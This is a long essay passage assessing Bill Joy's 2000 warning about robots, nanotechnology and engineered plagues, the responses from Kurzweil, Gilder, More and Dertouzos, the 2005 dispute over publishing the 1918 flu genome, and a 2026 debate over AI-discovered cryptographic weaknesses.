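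The biological weapons treaty is a poor precedent for this part of the plan. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for about twenty years. Negotiators were drafting an inspection system when Joy wrote, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The two conventions also ban weapons but allow peaceful research, whereas Joy wanted to limit knowledge itself.

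### Which parts need intelligent robots

The scenario in Kaczynski's passage, the ruinous competition Moravec describes and Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines all require machines at least as capable as people. Gray goo requires assemblers but no intelligence. An engineered plague requires neither, since viruses already replicate, and Joy's argument about disease would therefore hold even if every forecast about robots and nanotechnology failed.

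Later work in biology partly supports Joy. In 2002, researchers in New York made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, and a Canadian team later rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. But both teams were trained virologists with laboratories. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists in the early 1990s and still failed to kill anyone with anthrax, which suggests that knowledge alone is not quite enough.

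Robots fit the argument worst, because a robot that copies itself must also make its own chips. Joy called it "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species, but Markoff reported that Intel was spending more than $2 billion on each new chip factory. Hasslacher told Markoff that his own company worked with "laboratory beakers". Joy's robot species therefore depended on molecular electronics for cheap manufacture as well as for computing power. Software already copied itself freely, but Joy thought the worst it could do was disable a machine or a network. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disabled computers across England's health service, and hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments.

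The largest gap is between computing power and intelligence. Joy wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, and that after his whole career software was still not as reliable as he wanted. Yet the prospect of "human-level computing power" was enough to make him think he might be building the tools for humanity's replacement. Kurzweil had proposed brain scans as a source for the software, but Joy proposed no source. *Computing With Molecules* (Reed and Tour, 2000) also made the prospect of artificial brains depend mainly on circuit density. Much larger computers did eventually make much more capable programs possible, but only after researchers had found learning methods that could use them and collected enormous amounts of human writing for training.

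### Joy's dates in 2026

Joy expected molecular electronics to mature quickly and become "enormously lucrative" by about 2010, but it has done neither. In *Engineering Molecular Rectification*, Guo, Song and colleagues (2026) reviewed one of its simplest components, the rectifier, which lets current flow more easily in one direction than the other. Performance comparable to silicon has "proved elusive" after five decades, and most molecular rectifiers favour one direction by a factor of less than 1,000. The first reported indication that assembly on DNA templates could make single-molecule devices reliably and in quantity came only in 2025, in *Programmable self-assembly for scalable molecular electronic architectures*. In *Design of a molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)*, Merkle, Freitas and Allis (2025) described a design for a molecular transistor of 7,694 carbon and hydrogen atoms,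 which they analysed by computation.

Joy thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was quite likely by 2020. One difficulty is that machine designs borrowed from the everyday world work less well as they shrink, as Physics World's *the future of nanotechnology* pointed out. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, reported the use of molecular tools to add carbon atoms to a silicon surface and remove silicon atoms from it at chosen positions. An assembler would perform this sort of operation, and the work is a real advance towards Drexler's idea. But the tools work under a laboratory microscope and cannot build copies of themselves. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, still describes self-reproducing systems as "the frontier".

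Joy's forecast for computing power has held up much better. A fast personal computer in 2000 could perform at most about 4 billion 32-bit calculations per second. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, released in 2025, performs about 105 trillion, some 26,000 times as many. On Joy's schedule, the factor would have been about 100,000 by then, so progress was two doublings, or three years, behind. With the much coarser arithmetic that AI programs can use, the card is close to a million times as fast as the old machine. Engineers achieved this with silicon, by putting thousands of small processors on one chip. Joy was wrong to expect silicon to reach its limits around 2010 and wrong about what would replace it, but his forecast stayed fairly accurate because the two errors largely offset each other.

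## How Kurzweil, Gilder and others answered Joy

### The Stanford symposium

Joy and Kurzweil both spoke at a Stanford University symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" on 1 April 2000, as the *Wired* article was reaching readers. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organized the symposium, and the panel also included Hans Moravec, Ralph Merkle and the computer scientists John Holland and John Koza. No one on the panel argued Searle's side. The speakers disagreed mainly about how soon machines might match people and whether to give up dangerous technologies.

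Holland doubted the timetable because he thought people understood intelligence too poorly to build it. He compared the field with fusion power, which had made little progress in five decades despite billions of dollars. Even if Holland was right, that answered only Joy's worry about robots. Joy talked mostly about plagues, which he feared disturbed people would soon be able to start from their basements. Besides the arms-control treaties he had cited in his article, he suggested strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Strict liability might restrain a drug company, but it would not deter a lone attacker, and no company could pay for the harm from a pandemic.

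Merkle argued that people must first learn whether nanotechnology favours attack or defence. If it favours defence, a country that gives it up makes itself less safe, but if it favours attack, there is a case for restraint. Joy asked him about biological weapons, a hard case for Merkle because an attacker can release a disease in a day, while defenders may need months to develop a vaccine.

Answering Merkle's question also seems to require the research Joy wanted to limit, though calculation can answer part of it. Robert Freitas began those calculations that same month in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*. He calculated that replicators eating the biosphere would give off heat, and that a swarm slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take about 20 months to finish. A faster swarm would be hotter and easier to detect. Defenders who were watching for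 a swarm would therefore have some warning, but they would also need a way to fight back.

### "Promise and Peril"

Kurzweil gave a fuller answer that October in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He accepted most of Joy's premises. He wrote that routine biotechnology laboratories would soon have the means to create a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He put self-replicating nanomachines at least one decade away, and probably more than two. He said he had helped bring these dangers to Joy's attention, and that in debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such dangers impossible.

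Kurzweil rejected Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies. People with cancer were waiting for treatments that biotechnology might provide, and he thought a country that gave up technological progress would be committing "economic suicide". He also argued that nanotechnology was not a single project that anyone could cancel. Many separate groups were making things smaller for different reasons, and their work led to nanotechnology.

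Kurzweil quoted an unnamed "observer" to explain why nobody could drop the dangerous fields and keep the useful ones. The observer wrote that medicine depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on a society rich enough to pay for them. Kurzweil then revealed that the observer was Kaczynski, much as he had done in his book.

In the quotation, Kaczynski argues that nobody can remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones, yet Kurzweil went on to propose removing some of the bad parts. He can hold both views only if the good and bad parts of general knowledge are inseparable but particular devices can be given up on their own. That is plausible for nanomachines, since medicine doesn't need machines that can replicate in the wild. It is less plausible for viruses, because a laboratory that can build a harmless virus from its genetic sequence can use much the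 same equipment to build a lethal one. Joy proposed intervening earlier, before people had the knowledge.

Kurzweil also warned that bans on broad fields would push the work underground, where it would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation" and terrorists would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. The secret Soviet germ-weapons programme is good evidence that work can survive a ban. But secrecy slows research down, because scientists in hiding cannot recruit openly, buy specialized equipment freely or have outsiders check their work. Rules did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had secretly edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. A court sent him to prison for three years, and no large underground industry followed.

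### Fine-grained relinquishment

Under fine-grained relinquishment, researchers give up specific dangerous designs while the rest of the field continues. Kurzweil's main example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, under which nanotechnologists would not develop physical devices that can replicate in a natural environment. A replicator that runs on a purified chemical found only in factories, for instance, could not spread through a forest.

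His other example was Merkle's "broadcast architecture". A bacterium carries complete instructions for making another bacterium in its DNA, so it can multiply wherever it finds food. Merkle's machines would carry no such instructions and would have to get them from a secure central computer. If the computer stopped sending them, the machines would stop copying themselves.

Both measures would make a gray goo accident much less likely but would do little against sabotage. An intruder who took over the central computer could send harmful instructions, and a hostile engineer could build a replicator with the instructions inside. Kurzweil admitted that the broadcast architecture is impossible in ordinary biology, so it offers no protection against an engineered plague, the danger that he and Joy both expected first. He hoped that nanotechnology would eventually replace the DNA inside living things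 with codes from outside, but even then a terrorist would have no reason to use the safer kind of organism.

Kurzweil therefore wanted other protections too, including regulators, computer-assisted surveillance by the police, and an "immune" response specific to each technology.

### Computer viruses as a test case

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that an immune response could work. These self-replicating entities had not existed a few decades earlier, and when they first appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they infected. Programmers developed defences that Kurzweil called largely effective. He estimated the damage at much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit people get from computers, but did not explain how he arrived at that figure.

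He expected readers to object that computer viruses do not kill people, and argued that this strengthened his case. Because the viruses are mostly harmless to people, more people are willing to release them, and society's response is fairly relaxed. The response to a replicator that could kill on a large scale would be "vastly more intense".

Covid-19 supports Kurzweil's point about the intensity of the response. Governments closed borders and spent enormous sums, and vaccines arrived faster than for any earlier new disease. People were receiving them within a year of the virus's genome becoming public, but by then reported deaths had passed 1.5 million. Engineers can send a software repair around the world overnight and restore a damaged machine from a backup, but doctors have nothing comparable. Kurzweil may also be right that fewer people would release a lethal replicator, but one person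 might be enough. Comparing damage with benefits makes sense when losses are small and frequent, because the gains can make up for them, but not for a disaster that nobody survives.

Even in computing, defences work only if people use them. Microsoft had issued a repair two months before the WannaCry worm reached England's hospitals in 2017, but many machines still lacked it. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported that they also thought AI was helping defenders and that quick action could fix weaknesses that had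 accumulated for years. Kurzweil could fairly cite their view that AI was helping defenders, but the signatories plainly did not expect computing's immune system to work without human effort.

### Gilder, More and Dertouzos

Gilder, the host of Telecosm, was much less sympathetic to Joy. In "Stop Everything... It's Techno-Horror!", in the March 2001 issue of The American Spectator, he and Richard Vigilante argued that the dangers were mostly computer fantasy and that policing research would be tyranny. Kurzweil also opposed broad relinquishment, but he objected to their first claim because he thought the dangers were real. If the dangers were mostly fantasy, there would be little need for the precautions he proposed either.

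The charge of tyranny against Joy's plan for inspections has some merit, and it also applies to Kurzweil, who accepted police surveillance. But governments already control some research without becoming tyrannies. For example, American laboratories must register before they can keep anthrax or plague bacteria, and the people who handle the bacteria must pass a security check.

The philosopher Max More argued in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that partial relinquishment would be worse than none. He put the chance of worldwide agreement at practically zero and thought that if only responsible people stopped, they would be disarming themselves. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and work on defences. This is a serious argument about nanotechnology if the best defence against hostile nanomachines turns out to be better nanomachines,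 but it works badly for germ weapons, because a country cannot stop an epidemic by having another disease. More did not address germ weapons because he had dismissed genetic engineering as an insignificant danger. He also wrongly wrote that Joy had overheard Kurzweil talking with Moravec in the hotel bar.

Michael Dertouzos, the head of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, thought people were so bad at judging where technologies lead that they should not relinquish one by reason alone. Kurzweil answered him in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange of letters in Technology Review. He wrote that nobody has to foresee every use of a technology to see the danger in every college biotechnology laboratory being able to create pathogens. Kurzweil was right about this, because people who cannot predict where a technology leads also cannot predict that it will be safe.

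Dertouzos also argued that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology follows the ratio of good to evil people, which stays about the same over time. But the number of people who can do great harm may grow. Suppose one person in a million would release a plague if they could. If 1,000 people are able to make one, the chance that any of them would release it is about 0.1 percent. If 10 million people are able to make one, about ten of them would release it.

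| | Were the dangers feasible? | What should people restrict? |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | Yes | The pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge |
| Kurzweil | Yes | Specific designs, such as machines that replicate in the wild |
| More | Yes for nanotechnology and AI, but he thought genetic engineering an insignificant danger | Inherently dangerous designs, voluntarily, where safer ones exist |
| Dertouzos | Nobody could judge reliably | Nothing on reason alone, though he accepted ethical guidelines and regulation |
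| Gilder and Vigilante | Mostly not | They opposed policing research |

### The 1918 influenza genome

Joy and Kurzweil continued their debate in the Hoover Institution's *FUTURE SHOCK*, recorded on 7 December 2001. Four years later, they found a case on which they agreed.

In October 2005 American scientists announced that they had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. The US government put the virus's full genome in GenBank, a public database. Within days Kurzweil called for its removal, in KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005). Kurzweil and Joy made the case together in *A recipe for destruction* (2005), published in The New York Times on 17 October.

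They called publication "extremely foolish", in a passage that Boing Boing (2005) reprinted the same day. They described the genome as essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction, and considered it more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb for two reasons. Building a bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, while building a virus requires no rare material. A bomb in an American city might kill a million people, but a highly contagious virus could kill tens of millions.

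Kurzweil and Joy wanted international agreements among scientific organizations to limit such publications. Scientists could still announce a specific finding, such as an important mutation, and share the full genome with colleagues who gave security assurances. In a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, they also called for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against new viruses.

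Each man had moved toward the other's position. Joy was asking for much less than in 2000, since scientists could go on studying the virus as long as they kept its full sequence from the public. He had earlier dismissed shields but now wanted a crash programme to build one. Kurzweil's main examples of things to relinquish had been physical devices, but he now wanted to restrict information. Their agreement covered only one genome and left open how much other knowledge should be restricted.

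Their appeal came too late to keep the sequence secret. GenBank exchanges data daily with databases in Europe and Japan, and anyone could have downloaded it before the article appeared. The government instead restricted the reconstructed virus itself, adding it on 20 October 2005 to the list of agents that only registered laboratories may hold.

The reconstruction also proved useful. In 2010 Rafael Medina and colleagues reported that a vaccine against the 2009 pandemic strain protected mice against the 1918 virus, which suggests that the old virus would spread less easily today than Kurzweil and Joy feared. Nobody is known to have used the genome in an attack, but that is only weak evidence that publishing it was safe. Even if the chance of an attack had been 1 percent every year, the chance of 21 years without one would have been 81 percent.

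### Joy's later views

Joy left Sun in September 2003. Reiss interviewed him that December for *Wired* in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* and found him still worried about reckless science and runaway technology. By his 2006 TED talk, Joy was also willing to discuss the technologies that inspired him, and Singularity Weblog's *Bill Joy At TED* described his position as more even-handed.

Joy still did not share Kurzweil's view, though. In the talk he said that technology could help with education, the environment and pandemics but would not solve the larger problem he had raised in *Wired*. The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk* quotes him in an excerpt: "You can't solve a problem with the management of technology with more technology." That objection applies to Kurzweil's immune systems, which are also technology. Joy had asked for some of that technology himself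 in 2005, so he presumably thought defences were worth having but would not be enough.

Joy seems to have said little in public about AI since then. In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, excerpted in Afflictor's *The City Becomes A Simulation Of Itself*, he discussed AI as part of a system that would use sensors to simulate a city and predict its traffic. He took the idea from *Mirror Worlds*, by David Gelernter, the friend Kaczynski had injured. He showed no sign in that passage of his old fear of a robot species.

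### Cryptography in December 2026

The question of whether to limit research or only its publication came up again in 2026, over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but did not announce a pause in the research.

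VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency, and the Trump administration asked the companies to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

The day before the joint statement, the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), arguing against slowing such research. She accepted that researchers should be careful about how they disclose discoveries that threaten systems in use. But she thought slowing discovery itself was a mistake, because nobody can assume that mathematical results will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She disclosed in the article that she co-founded a company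 that sells encryption products. The two AI companies cited her in their statement.

Withholding the methods resembles what Kurzweil and Joy wanted for the influenza genome, while a pause is closer to what Joy proposed in 2000. Goldwasser's case for continuing is stronger in cryptography than it would be in virology, because defenders already have a replacement in the newer "post-quantum" standards. These rest on different mathematics, and the reported weaknesses do not affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Others may also be able to find the weaknesses, since two companies found them separately, and this would limit what a pause by either company could achieve.

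However, every further result gives a thief something more valuable to steal, and most organizations have not yet switched. Switching will not protect old messages, because a spy who has stored encrypted traffic can decrypt it once a method becomes available. A short pause might therefore have helped if everyone had observed it. The administration was dealing with only a few American companies, but according to VandeHei it was unclear whether all of them had stopped.
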